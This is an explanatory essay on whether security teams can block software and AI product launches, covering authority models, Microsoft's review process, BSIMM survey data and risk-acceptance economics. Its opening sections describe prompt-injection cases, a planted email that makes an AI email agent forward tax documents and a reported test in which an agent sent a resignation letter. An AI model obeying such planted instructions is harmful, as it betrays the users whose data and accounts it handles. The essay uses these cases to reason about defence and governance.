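# How Much Power Security Teams Have to Stop AI Product Launches

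## What would it mean for a security team to have a veto?

Software companies usually have a security team examine a product before release. The team looks for ways an intruder could attack or misuse the product and reports what it finds. Companies differ over who then decides whether to release the product, and over whether the security team's objection is advice or stops the release. A stopped release can be delayed for an afternoon or for months. A team may have the power to stop a launch without ever having used it, and neither having that power nor using it shows that customers ended up safer.

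Suppose a company wants to ship an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools with limited supervision. The agent reads a customer's email, answers and files messages, and sends attachments. A week before launch, a reviewer emails the test account an ordinary-looking message with an instruction hidden in the text. When the reviewer asks for a summary of the morning's email, the agent follows the hidden instruction and forwards the customer's tax documents to an outside address.

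In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker instead of the user. The example is partly real. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated testing found against the agent in Atlas, its AI browser. The test used a planted email that instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the planted email and sent the resignation letter instead.

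A company may not be able to fix prompt injection by delaying a launch for a week. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and predicts the next piece of text from the whole. Nothing inside the model reliably separates instructions from other text, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older and similar attack, an intruder types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat whatever arrives as data. David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have such a fix. A company can lower the odds of an attack and limit the damage, but somebody has to take responsibility for the risk that remains.

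Suppose a company's security reviewer is examining an AI agent that a product executive has promised to customers by a certain date. This examination, called a security review, covers the agent's design, code and test results. The product executive wants it to end in a sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person that the release may go ahead. The reviewer works for the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting the company's systems, data and often its products. The CISO may report to the chief executive or to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's information technology.

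### Five degrees of authority

What the CISO can do with the reviewer's finding depends on which of five arrangements the company has.

1. The company informs the team. The product executive sends the CISO a launch date. The reviewer can write back about the hostile message, but nobody has to read the reply before the agent goes out.

2. The company must consult the team. The product executive has to ask for the finding and may then ship in spite of it. The team gains a hearing and a paper trail, so that after an incident nobody can plead ignorance.

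3. The team can hold the release until a senior person decides. The finding stops the launch on the spot. The CISO and the product executive take their quarrel to the chief executive, who picks a side. Until the chief executive gets round to it, the agent stays off the market.

4. The team can hold the release unless a named executive overrides in writing. Now the hold stands by default. One identified person can lift it, by signing a statement that the agent can be hijacked through a customer's inbox and that it will ship anyway. The signature is an override, and also a risk acceptance: the signer answers for what follows.

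5. The team has a veto. The agent does not ship until the CISO agrees, and nobody in the ordinary management of the company, the chief executive included, can lift the hold. A board of directors could still dismiss the CISO or rewrite the rule, so even a veto binds only until the board acts.

A security team's power increases most when it goes from being consulted to being able to hold a launch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line, arguing that a person who can recommend stopping, request a delay or publish concerns does not have the power to stop anything. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) reaches a similar view by looking at the control of nuclear materials, ethics boards for medical research, and export licensing. In those fields, a veto applies at a particular decision point and binds everyone, whereas recommendations and voluntary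 frameworks have failed to restrain people with a motive to ignore them. The comparison somewhat overstates a CISO's power, because governments back those regimes with sanctions and criminal penalties, while a CISO's authority comes from the employer whose launch is in question.

The fourth arrangement resembles established practice in American government computing. NIST, the US standards institute, defines authorization as a senior official's management decision to let a system operate and explicitly accept the risk. Under a companion definition, that official formally assumes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. Here the security specialist supplies the evidence and a manager signs. That division suits prompt injection rather well, because a hold that lasts until someone fixes the fault could last forever. A CISO with the power to hold the email agent would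 more likely use it to negotiate what the agent may do. David C passes on the rule of thumb that a model should have no more privileges than a stranger while it processes that stranger's message. An agent built that way could summarise the hostile email but could not send the tax documents.

By their own account, large technology companies seem to divide between the upper degrees and the middle one. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 US business leaders at technology firms with 5,000 or more staff. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt important projects that failed the company's safety and ethical standards, and 42% said a halt needed the board or the chief executive. The poll asked about governance leaders, not security teams, and the answers describe what executives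 believe the rules to be. The same executives reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, and a hold can't stop a project that nobody submits for review.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate. But they argue that a superior who has not studied the matter, and who broadly shares the subordinate's aims, does better to approve the subordinate's recommendation than to guess, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

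To apply the model to the email agent, suppose the chief executive has the right to decide and the security team makes recommendations. Let E be the probability that the chief executive comes to understand the choice independently, and e the probability that the team does. The team has real authority when it understands the choice and the chief executive does not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If, to use invented numbers, the chief executive understands 20% of launches and the team understands 90%, the team's advice decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of launches, even though the team has no formal right to decide any. If a former security engineer who understands 70% of launches became chief executive, that share would fall to 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, with no change in the rules.

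A security team's power also affects how hard it looks for problems. In the model, a subordinate investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × b, where E is the probability that the superior steps in and b is what the subordinate gains from getting the preferred outcome. The subordinate therefore has less reason to look hard when the superior is more likely to step in. Giving the subordinate the right to decide restores the incentive, but the superior gives up control. This is an economic case for giving security teams more than an advisory role, because a reviewer who expects to be overruled has less reason to spend the week looking for the hostile email.

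A team can also have the right to stop a launch without having real control over the decision. If the CISO has to sign off on launches, the CISO is the superior in the model, and the product engineers, who built the agent and know what it can reach, are the subordinates who propose. If three reviewers face thirty launches a quarter, the CISO will understand few of them and approve most of the rest on the engineers' word. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes of such rubber-stamping. When a product has a shorter selling life, each week of checking uses up a larger share of it, so the superior stops checking and approves sooner. The engineers may also share less with the CISO, because subordinates in the model prefer to withhold information that would make it easier to overrule them when their aims differ enough from the superior's. A launch veto could therefore leave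 a security team less well informed than it was as an adviser.

Still, the right to refuse is useful even to a CISO who understands nothing about the agent. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the possible choices would do real harm, a superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces checkable evidence that the proposal is not the harmful one. Engineers can supply that evidence for many faults, but if David C is right, they probably can't for prompt injection. In that case, the most a CISO can demand is proof that a hijacked agent couldn't do much damage.

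Their model also helps explain the purpose of the written override in the fourth arrangement. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a superior delegates a decision but can take it back by accepting a penalty, and so will do it only when the stakes outweigh the penalty. Signing one's name to a known fault is a penalty of this kind. If nobody reads the form and nobody's career depends on it, the signature carries no penalty and the fourth arrangement works like the third. But if no executive would dare to sign, the team has something close to a veto.

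### Security and safety, model and product

At a company that develops its own AI models, the safety team, which tests whether a model is dangerous or misbehaves, may also have a say in the launch. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. The paper gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental corruption. But a forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against forgery takes cryptography and a secret key. Under this distinction, it is a safety problem if the email agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder, and a security problem if a planted message makes it send out tax documents.

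Security and safety problems can overlap. Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as a security problem, but they also note that excessive trust, a training flaw and therefore a safety problem, makes a model easier to hijack. Either team might find the hostile email, and a company that let only one of them hold a launch would need to know which team had found it.

OpenAI shows how safety and security can be separate functions. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* reports that in March 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up direct oversight of the company's safety and security teams. A few months earlier, the company had advertised for a head of preparedness, a safety role, to run tests of dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds and determine when a release needed further safeguards or restrictions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that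 this work feeds into decisions about whether and how models and features come out, which means the safety side is consulted but may or may not have any further power over a launch. The term "cybersecurity" can blur the distinction between the two functions. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson disputing a report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team and saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities all reported to the head of safety. Cybersecurity there refers to what a model could do to other people's computers, which is a separate question from whether an outsider can hijack the email agent.

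Releasing a model also differs from releasing a product. The model is the trained system, and the product is the model plus a mailbox, permissions, a confirmation screen and other surrounding parts. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, on safety work shaping "key model, product and launch decisions". These decisions can be made separately. A safety team may clear a model in March, and another group may connect it to email in June. Only then can a stranger's message cause it to move a customer's documents. David C measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and the product team chooses those tools. Fixes can also apply to the model or to the rest of the product. After its testing found new attacks on Atlas, OpenAI retrained the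 model to resist them and strengthened the safeguards around it. When a company buys its model from a developer, its CISO can hold back the company's own product but has no say over the model's release.

### What would settle the question

We can learn very little from a launch alone about who had power over it. When OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, its CISO, Dane Stuckey, publicly addressed the risk of prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported the protections he listed, including a mode in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. Stuckey also called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement reproduced in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). So OpenAI released Atlas with a known security problem it had not solved. These public facts are consistent with all five degrees of power. Stuckey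 may have had a veto and judged the protections good enough, or he may only have been able to advise.

A security team's veto would be clearer if written rules named who can hold a release, on what grounds, and who can lift the hold. Many organizations seem unsure of this even for AI systems they already run. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. When asked who bore ultimate responsibility, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or chief technology officer, and 13% the CISO, while 20% did not know. ISACA adds in its commentary that a written policy is weaker than it looks if nobody can quickly say who may halt a system and under what conditions.

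A record of held launches would show that the team's power to stop them works. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They don't treat the number of stops as a score. They think the most telling figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything. For the email agent, the launch record might show that the reviewer objected and the agent then lost its ability to send attachments.

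Recorded overrides are harder to interpret. Aghion and Tirole propose counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that the count misses proposals people never make because they expect to lose. Similarly, Schuman (2023) writes in *CISOs Need Backing to Take Charge of Security* that some CISOs approve projects they know they should not because they fear being overridden. A company with no overrides in five years may have executives who defer to the CISO, or a CISO who has given up objecting. Comparing the number of objections with the number of overrides would help distinguish the two.

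Researchers could not tell from these records whether the power does any good. They would need data on outcomes, such as breaches, hijacked accounts and harm to customers. The effect of stopping the email agent would be hard to measure, because a blocked launch produces no incidents to count and nobody observes what would have happened had it gone ahead. Researchers therefore have to compare companies that give their security chiefs more authority with companies that give them less, and those companies will differ in other ways too.

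## How do software companies review security before a release?

Software companies usually check a product's security at several points between the first plan and the release. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the checks at Microsoft, where both authors worked in the security unit. Microsoft also counted the faults found in its products before and after it introduced the checks, which provides some evidence about their results. The company has since replaced much of this process, but other companies still borrow from it when they write their own.

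### Microsoft's process in 2005

In early 2002, when Windows Server 2003 was already in testing, Microsoft had its developers carry out a "security push", an intensive period of reviewing code and looking for ways to attack it. Lipner and Howard admit that the push came during testing only because the product happened to be at that stage. Security pushes disrupted product teams' plans and schedules, and Lipner and Howard doubt the pushes would have got far without active support from top management. Microsoft then spread the work over the whole of development and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner recalls briefing the senior leadership and getting its authorization to go ahead.

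By March 2005, Microsoft was making its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) compulsory for any software that handled personal or sensitive information, that organizations would use, or that connected to a network. Games for very young children were exempt. Howard said the requirement covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*).

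At Microsoft, a product team began by asking the central security team for an adviser, known to staff as a "security buddy". The adviser reviewed the team's plans and told it which security milestones it would have to meet, depending on the project's size, complexity and risk. The adviser stayed with the product until release and kept the team's managers informed about whether the security work was on track, so that problems would not surprise them at the end. The adviser's role was to help the product team solve its own problems. Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small compared with its engineering staff and left responsibility for secure software with the people who wrote it.

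During design, the product team carried out threat modelling. For each component, it listed what was worth protecting and how an attacker might reach it, estimated how likely each kind of harm was, and chose countermeasures. In an email program, for example, the stored messages need protecting, and attackers could get in through the code that opens attachments. The team would ask what a malformed attachment could do to that code, and might decide to run the code with fewer privileges. Developers and testers then knew which code needed the most attention. The central security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. Lipner and Howard present that ranking as the team's opinion, and point out that bug counts understate the value of threat modelling because they don't include the faults it prevents.

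The release criteria were also set during the design phase. Microsoft set basic criteria for the whole company, and a product team could add its own. Lipner and Howard give the example of a team working on a new version of a product that is already under heavy attack. The team might refuse to ship the new version until a set period had passed without an outsider reporting a vulnerability that affected it, so the developers would have to find such vulnerabilities before outsiders did.

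While writing the code, developers used static analysis tools, which scan a program's text for known kinds of mistakes, and fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Trained developers also read the code, because the tools missed some problems. Once the product was complete and outside users were trying it, the team held another security push, which also covered code carried over from earlier versions.

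The Final Security Review took place two to six months before the software was finished, when the product was stable and the team expected only minor changes beyond security fixes. The central security team ran it, so the reviewers came from outside the product team. The product team filled in a questionnaire, and one of the reviewers interviewed its members. The reviewers then rechecked bugs first labelled as security faults and later dismissed, to make sure the dismissals were right. They also checked whether the product could withstand attacks recently reported against similar software. For a major version, they did penetration testing, in which they tried to break into the product themselves, and sometimes hired contractors to help.

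According to Lipner and Howard, the review gave the product team and top management an overall picture of how well the software was likely to hold up under attack, rather than a simple pass or fail. No review could find every remaining vulnerability, so a pass could not mean that the product was free of them. A poor result was also evidence that something had gone wrong months earlier. If penetration testers find many faults, the design work and code reviews missed them, and fixing only those faults will leave others in place. Lipner and Howard recommend going back to the earlier phase and dealing with the cause, for instance by improving the training or the tools. A team can do that with several months left, but if it gets the poor result a week before launch, it can only release the product anyway or delay it.

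The 2005 paper is clearer about the reviewers' independence than about their power. It makes the review compulsory but describes the result mainly as information for managers, which is closer to a duty to consult the security team than to a power to block the release. O'Reilly's *Stage 9*, a chapter from a later book on the SDL, is stricter and requires a product to pass the review before it ships. Howard told Network World that Microsoft had delayed Windows Server 2003 for nine months because of security issues, but he did not say who ordered the delay. The security pushes relied heavily on top management, so the delay may reflect the executives' priorities more than the security team's authority.

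### The counts before and after

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of the process, and its predecessor, Windows 2000, had gone through none of it. Lipner and Howard compare the number of security bulletins (notices telling customers about a security problem and its fix) that Microsoft issued for each system in its first year. Naraine's report on the paper gives the totals as 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. Howard had published other comparisons for Microsoft in 2004, including figures for the database product SQL Server and the mail server Exchange before and after a major update to each. Microsoft later released a count for a longer period.

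| What was counted | Period | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server, critical or important bulletins (Microsoft) | First 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Windows server, bulletins (Naraine) | First year | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Windows server, vulnerabilities (Microsoft) | First two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| SQL Server 2000, bulletins (Microsoft) | 15 months either side of the update | 13 | 3 | 77% |
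| Exchange 2000, bulletins (Microsoft) | 21 months either side of the update | 7 | 1 | 86% |

Every comparison shows an improvement, though its size depends a good deal on how the faults were counted. An extra 45 days can hardly explain the difference between the first two rows, so the counting rules were probably different. The 42% fall over two and a half years is much smaller than the early figures, perhaps because people kept finding faults in the newer product, or because Microsoft had by then switched from counting bulletins to counting vulnerabilities, and one bulletin can cover several.

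Critics noticed the problem at the time. Neowin's *Windows Server 2003 Security Record Questioned* reports that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, disputed the fall from 40 to 9 and counted differently. Others objected that Microsoft had changed its severity ratings between the two products. In Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), Howard answered that the company had re-rated the older bulletins under the newer rules. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that Microsoft rated the bulletins for both products.

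The larger difficulty is that Microsoft changed so much at once between the two versions of Windows. It trained its engineers, gave itself nine more months, scanned and reread the code, and switched off features that most customers didn't need. Switching off features can improve security a lot by itself. Lipner and Howard report that the web server in Windows Server 2003 had needed only one bulletin in two years, for a fault in a component that Microsoft no longer installed by default. They also say the final review significantly affected the default settings, so the reviewers deserve some credit for the improvement. But these counts don't show how much of the improvement came from the review, let alone from any power to refuse a release. The counts also cover only faults that people reported, not how many customers were attacked.

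Lipner and Howard say it is premature to claim conclusively that Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) improves security, but they also conclude that Microsoft's experience shows it to be effective at reducing vulnerabilities. The first statement fits their evidence better, though the process as a whole probably helped.

### Microsoft's later rules

By 2012, Microsoft's published guidance had given the adviser more control over releases. Microsoft's *Phase 5* lists three possible outcomes of a Final Security Review. A product can pass, it can pass with recorded exceptions, or the adviser and the product team can fail to agree. If they fail to agree, the adviser cannot approve the product, and it cannot be released unless higher management decides otherwise. A team that skipped the required paperwork or falsely claimed that its product was exempt failed immediately, and its executives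 were notified.

The timetable was also shorter. In the guidance, Microsoft told teams to schedule the review for four to six weeks before release, whereas Lipner and Howard had allowed two to six months. The review could take from a few days to six weeks, so a difficult one could use up all the remaining time. Online services, which change far more often than boxed software, also needed a security score of B or better. Microsoft warned that the guidance was an example and not an exact account of how it secured all its own products.

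Microsoft's current description of the SDL still makes the process compulsory for every development team and requires checks and approvals in each phase, from requirements to release. It does not mention a Final Security Review, though someone must review all the threat models before a release. Most of the checking it describes happens each time a developer submits code. Automated tools scan the submission for security flaws, passwords left in the text, weak encryption and outside components with known vulnerabilities. Someone other than the author must then review the code. If the tools or the reviewer find a problem, the author must fix it and resubmit the code.

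Developers often run into this power, but it stops a piece of code rather than a launch. The standard for independence is also different. In 2005 the final reviewers came from a central security team, while the current rule requires only that the reviewer did not write the code, so a close colleague could qualify. The page has no information on who gives the approval at the release phase or who can overrule it.

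Microsoft also releases new versions in stages. A new version goes first to the team that built it, then to all Microsoft employees, then to outside customers who have asked for early versions, and finally to everyone, again in stages. Each group uses it for some days before the next one gets it. A staged release is good at revealing crashes, because ordinary use triggers them. But a security hole may cause no trouble until someone looks for it, so a week without problems among employees is weaker evidence that a product is secure than that it is stable.

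### How common checkpoints and sign-off are

The best available figures on other companies come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a recurring study by the security company Black Duck. Its assessors interview the people who run a company's software security programme and record which of 128 activities they carry out. BSIMM16 (Black Duck, 2026) covers 111 organizations, including banks, healthcare companies and software vendors.

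Three of the activities directly concern the power to stop a release. The figures for BSIMM15, the previous edition, come from the official scorecard in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. The BSIMM16 figures are unofficial.

| Activity | BSIMM15 (121 firms) | BSIMM16 (111 firms, unofficial) |
|---|---|---|
| Has security checkpoints | 109 (90.1%) | 100 (90.1%) |
| Enforces them and tracks exceptions | 72 (59.5%) | 71 (64.0%) |
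| Requires security sign-off before release | 69 (57.0%) | 62 (55.9%) |

The unofficial counts fit what Black Duck has announced. In those counts, the share of firms that offer developers security advice through open collaboration channels rises from 31.4% to 40.5%. This relative increase of 29% matches the one in Black Duck's press release.

Having checkpoints is the most common of the three activities, and it requires very little. Securitm's *OWASP Building Security In Maturity Model* reproduces the BSIMM15 definitions, and BSIMM16 left the framework's structure unchanged. A firm gets credit if it has chosen points in development at which to gather the information for a go/no-go decision. The definition explicitly does not require the firm to enforce any conditions. Its security group can collect the test results, give an informed opinion and make no attempt to stop the project. A company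 whose security team is only consulted would therefore count among the 90%.

Enforcing a checkpoint is closer to holding a release, because every project must either meet the stated conditions or get an exception through a defined process. Even small code changes are supposed to comply. By the unofficial BSIMM16 counts, at least 29 of the firms with checkpoints do not enforce them this way. The definition of enforcement does not specify who grants exceptions, so a firm that enforces its checkpoints might give that decision to the CISO or to the executive who wants to ship.

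In BSIMM, "security sign-off" means that a risk owner, who may well be a business manager, signs for the state of the software before release, using criteria that the security group has approved. The policy might require that person to acknowledge serious faults that remain unfixed or security steps that the team skipped. BSIMM has a separate sign-off for legal and regulatory compliance risks, in which the risk owner signs and the security group advises. A firm can therefore require sign-off on every release even if its security team has never been able to block a release.

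The study also over-represents firms with established security programmes. According to Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), the project began in 2008 by interviewing organizations known to be highly effective at software security, and its participants today are firms that use BSIMM to manage their own programmes. They are also large, with 223,700 developers across the 111 organizations in BSIMM16, or about 2,000 each. Enforced checkpoints are probably rarer among software companies in general, and even in this group more than a third do not seem to have them.

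Comparisons between BSIMM editions need care because the participating firms change. BSIMM14 alone added 23 firms and dropped 23. Between the last two editions, the number of firms that enforce checkpoints fell by one, but their share rose because fewer firms took part. The scorecard covers rules and routines that an assessor has confirmed exist. It does not record how often a checkpoint stopped anything, or whether firms that enforce checkpoints have fewer breaches.

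### From a final review to automated checks

A review like the one Microsoft held in 2005 suits a product released every few years but works badly for a service that changes daily, because there is no finished version to review and no quiet months before release. Companies also have far too few reviewers. The 130 firms in BSIMM14 had about 3,600 people in their software security groups, 270,000 developers and 97,000 applications, or one specialist for every 75 developers and 27 applications. If each application were updated weekly, each specialist would have to judge more than five releases per working day and would end up rubber-stamping them, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

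Companies have built security checks into the software that assembles and releases their products. Someone sets a rule in advance, such as a ban on releasing code with a known critical vulnerability, and the system automatically blocks any code that breaks it. BSIMM14 links the recent growth in enforced checkpoints to this kind of automation. Under the BSIMM definition of sign-off, a risk owner may also sign acceptance criteria once and let the system apply them to each release, as long as someone keeps verifying that the criteria are still right and the automation still works.

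Automated checks can stop a release without anyone from the security team present, and a product manager cannot get past them by arguing. Most of the control belongs to whoever writes the rules, sets the thresholds and can switch a check off. A security team that owns the rules can hold up thousands of releases a year, but it has very little power if the product team can edit them.

Most firms have automated security testing but not the decision to move a product forward. In BSIMM15, 106 of the 121 firms used automated tools to review code. Only 11 let software move a product from one phase of development to the next, with people taking part at their own pace and often optionally. Claims of rapid growth in this area deserve some caution. Synopsys, which used to publish the study, announced a 43% increase in security tests triggered automatically by events during development, but the scorecard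 shows this activity at only 8 of the 121 firms.

Tools are also better at finding a password left in the code or an outdated component than at judging whether a product should be able to do a certain thing at all. That is a question for design review, which is much less common in the BSIMM15 figures. Only 56 firms, or 46%, carried out design reviews for their high-risk applications. The email agent that forwards tax documents to a stranger might pass every code scan, because the problem is what it has permission to do.

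The spread of AI-written code strengthens the case for automating security review. Black Duck argues that manual review cannot keep up with code produced at machine speed, and that such code can look polished while leaving out important security controls. Black Duck sells application security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the number of developers per reviewer supports its claim about manual review. Black Duck also says that AI can introduce subtle logic faults that automated scanners were not designed to detect, which weakens the case for automation. More code therefore gets through on automated checks alone, while some of its faults become harder for those checks to find.

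### Oversight in the product organization

At many companies, the organization that builds a product is now also responsible for its security. *A CISO's Guide to Steering AppSec in the Era of DevSecOps* (2025) reports a survey of 200 chief information security officers (CISOs) at organizations with annual revenues above $750 million and at least 180 developers. The security vendor Checkmarx paid for the survey. Half of the respondents said the CISO's organization was responsible for securing the software products their company sold, 43% said the product organization was, and 7% said their company sold no software products. Among the surveyed companies that sell software products, about 46% therefore leave security to the product organization.

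The report describes this as a shift away from central security teams. One year's answers can't show a shift, but they do show that the arrangement is common among large companies. The question was about responsibility for security, not the right to stop a release. A CISO might keep that right while product teams do the daily work, and the report says CISOs retain the final say over security strategy.

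Security staff who work closely with developers know the product, hear about changes early, and can object while a design is still easy to change. Lipner and Howard wanted much the same from Microsoft's "security buddies", and also wanted security skills spread across every product team. But in 2005 those buddies belonged to the central team, and someone from outside the product team always carried out the final review. A company that moves both the advice and the final review into the product organization loses that outside check. The survey report warns of "shadow security", where the CISO cannot see everything product teams do.

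Developers also have more influence over the checks than an organization chart would suggest. According to the report, developers in many companies can formally or informally veto the choice of security tools. The survey also asked how well developers and the security programme fitted together, and respondents could choose several answers. 34% said they had processes, tools and targets designed to suit developers, but developers ignored them, while 33% said developers followed them. Only 18% said the security team designed the programme and developers had to accept it.

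Checkmarx could benefit from a gloomy picture, since the report blames scattered tools and patchy coverage, problems that security vendors offer to solve. The finding about who is responsible for products is less suspect because it doesn't obviously help sell anything. It means that at many large companies, the executive who has promised customers a launch date may also be in charge of the people who review the product's security.

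## Who decides when security objects and the business wants to ship?

A security review can find a fault that nobody can fix by the launch date, such as the email agent's weakness to planted messages, when the product executive still wants to launch on Monday. Companies with a formal process usually settle this dispute through risk acceptance, in which a manager signs off on launching with the known fault. The signature is routine if the security team agrees that the risk is tolerable, but it overrides the team if they have placed a hold.

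### How a company accepts a risk

First, someone rates the fault, say from low to critical, based on how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do. The reviewer might rate the email fault high, because anyone can send the agent a message and the agent can open every document in the mailbox. The rating determines who has to sign off. In a simple scheme, a team leader can accept a low risk, a director a medium one, a vice president a high one, and only the chief executive a critical one. A product team that wants to avoid going to the vice president therefore has a reason to argue for a medium rating. It might point out, truthfully, that nobody has yet used the attack against a real customer. A company can make this harder by having someone outside the product team set the rating and by recording every change to it.

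Next, a manager whose rank matches the fault's severity signs, because the signer should be responsible for everything the fault could damage. If the agent shares a login system with the company's payroll service, a breach could spread well beyond email, and the director who runs the email product should not accept that risk for payroll. Schuman quotes Derek Andrews, who directs cybersecurity operations at a large nonprofit, asking why companies let someone in marketing accept a risk that could hit every other unit. Andrews adds that the CISO takes the blame afterwards, and that no chief financial officer would let units approve their own financial risks this way. The comparison is a little unfair, since finance departments do let managers spend up to a limit. Matching rank to severity applies the same idea to security, provided the limits reflect how far the damage could spread.

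The exception also needs an expiry date and a compensating control, which is a safeguard that reduces the risk while the fault remains. For example, the agent might have to ask the customer before it sends any attachment, and the exception might lapse after 90 days. The product team would then have to fix the fault or persuade a manager to sign again. Without an expiry date, an exception meant for one launch becomes permanent, and the people who remember the reason for it change jobs. The control can also disappear if customers complain about the constant confirmation requests and the product team removes them without anyone realizing that the exception depended on them.

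Finally, someone has to keep a list of exceptions and follow up on the ones that are due. Most of the firms in BSIMM16 seem to track exceptions, but tracking them doesn't fix the underlying problems. Venture in Security's newsletter essay *Security is not the department of “No”* (2025) describes a "scan-and-ticket" routine in which security staff scan systems, file a ticket for each problem and pass it to a team that may not act. Filing the ticket comes to count as finishing the job. Much the same happens when managers renew exceptions without reading them.

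This process can't help if a product team never enters it. Forrester's *CISO Influence Gone Awry*, written from the perspective of a former security chief, describes a business unit that decided on its own to skip code and penetration testing, which could have left an important product exposed. The unit had stopped consulting the security team because it had become so confident in its own understanding of security, not because it was hostile to it. Forrester advises companies to settle in advance when security takes part and who has the authority to approve.

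### What the product head and the security head stand to lose

Even a well-run process doesn't settle who should have the final word. To see why this matters, suppose that delaying a launch costs a company $2 million and eliminates the risk of a breach, which would cost $100 million. If the chance of a breach is p, shipping has an expected cost of p × $100 million, so the company should wait if p is above 2%.

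The product head and the security head don't bear these costs in the same proportions as the company. The product head's bonus and reputation depend on the launch date, so suppose the product head feels the whole $2 million cost of delay but only a quarter of the $100 million loss from a breach, or $25 million. The product head will then wait only if p × $25 million exceeds $2 million, which means p must be above 8%. Suppose the security head feels the whole $100 million loss but only a tenth of the cost of delay, or $200,000. The security head will then wait whenever p is above 0.2%.

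| Chance of a breach | Cheaper choice for the company | Product head | Security head | Expected cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Ship | Ships | Ships | None |
| 1% | Ship | Ships | Waits | $1 million |
| 5% | Wait | Ships | Waits | $3 million |
| 10% | Wait | Waits | Waits | None |

If the product head makes the final decision, the company ships products it should have held whenever the chance of a breach is between 2% and 8%. If the security head decides, the company holds products it should have shipped whenever the chance is between 0.2% and 2%. Outside those ranges, both would make the same decision.

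A single mistake by the product head can cost more than one by the security head. When the chance of a breach is just under 8%, shipping costs the company almost $6 million more than waiting, while the security head's worst mistake wastes about $1.8 million. But the total depends on how often each kind of launch comes up. Suppose 95 of 100 launches have a 0.5% chance of a breach and the other five have a 5% chance. The security head would delay the 95 safer launches and waste $1.5 million on each, or $142.5 million. The product head would ship the five riskier ones at an expected extra cost of $3 million each, or $15 million. With these two kinds of launch, giving the product head the decision costs more once over a third of launches are the riskier kind. A company that mostly ships small changes would therefore be unwise to give its security head the last word on everything, but doing so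 might make sense for a company that mostly ships agents with access to customers' files.

Both people in the example correctly work out what is best given what they stand to lose, so neither is careless or timid. A person has the right incentives when they bear the same share of the cost of a breach as of a late launch, whether that share is all of it or a tenth. A chief executive comes closer to this than either subordinate, but usually knows less about the fault, which is the difficulty Aghion and Tirole describe. The company could instead change what the product head stands to lose, for instance by holding whoever signs an exception as accountable for a breach as for a late launch.

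The example also depends on everyone agreeing about p. If the product team persuades the chief executive that a 5% risk is only 1%, the chief executive will apply the right rule and still ship a product that the company should have held. Arguing down a rating on a form has the same effect, although the form describes the risk in words instead of as a probability.

Assuming that a delay removes all the risk is optimistic, particularly for prompt injection. If it removed only half, the company should wait only when the chance of a breach is above 4%. Often a limited launch is better than either shipping the full product or waiting. Suppose the company could launch on time without letting the agent send attachments, losing $500,000 in sales but removing 80% of the risk. At a 5% chance of a breach, shipping the full product has an expected cost of $5 million, and waiting costs $2 million if it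 removes all the risk. The limited launch costs $500,000 plus a remaining 1% chance of losing $100 million, for an expected total of $1.5 million. With these numbers, the limited launch is the cheapest option when the original risk is between about 0.6% and 7.5%, which covers most of the range in which the two heads would disagree.

Finally, the $100 million is only the company's loss. If a breach cost its customers another $100 million, counting everyone's losses would lower the threshold for waiting from 2% to 1%. So even an executive who weighs the company's costs perfectly would ship some products that customers would rather see held.

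### Can security refuse a launch?

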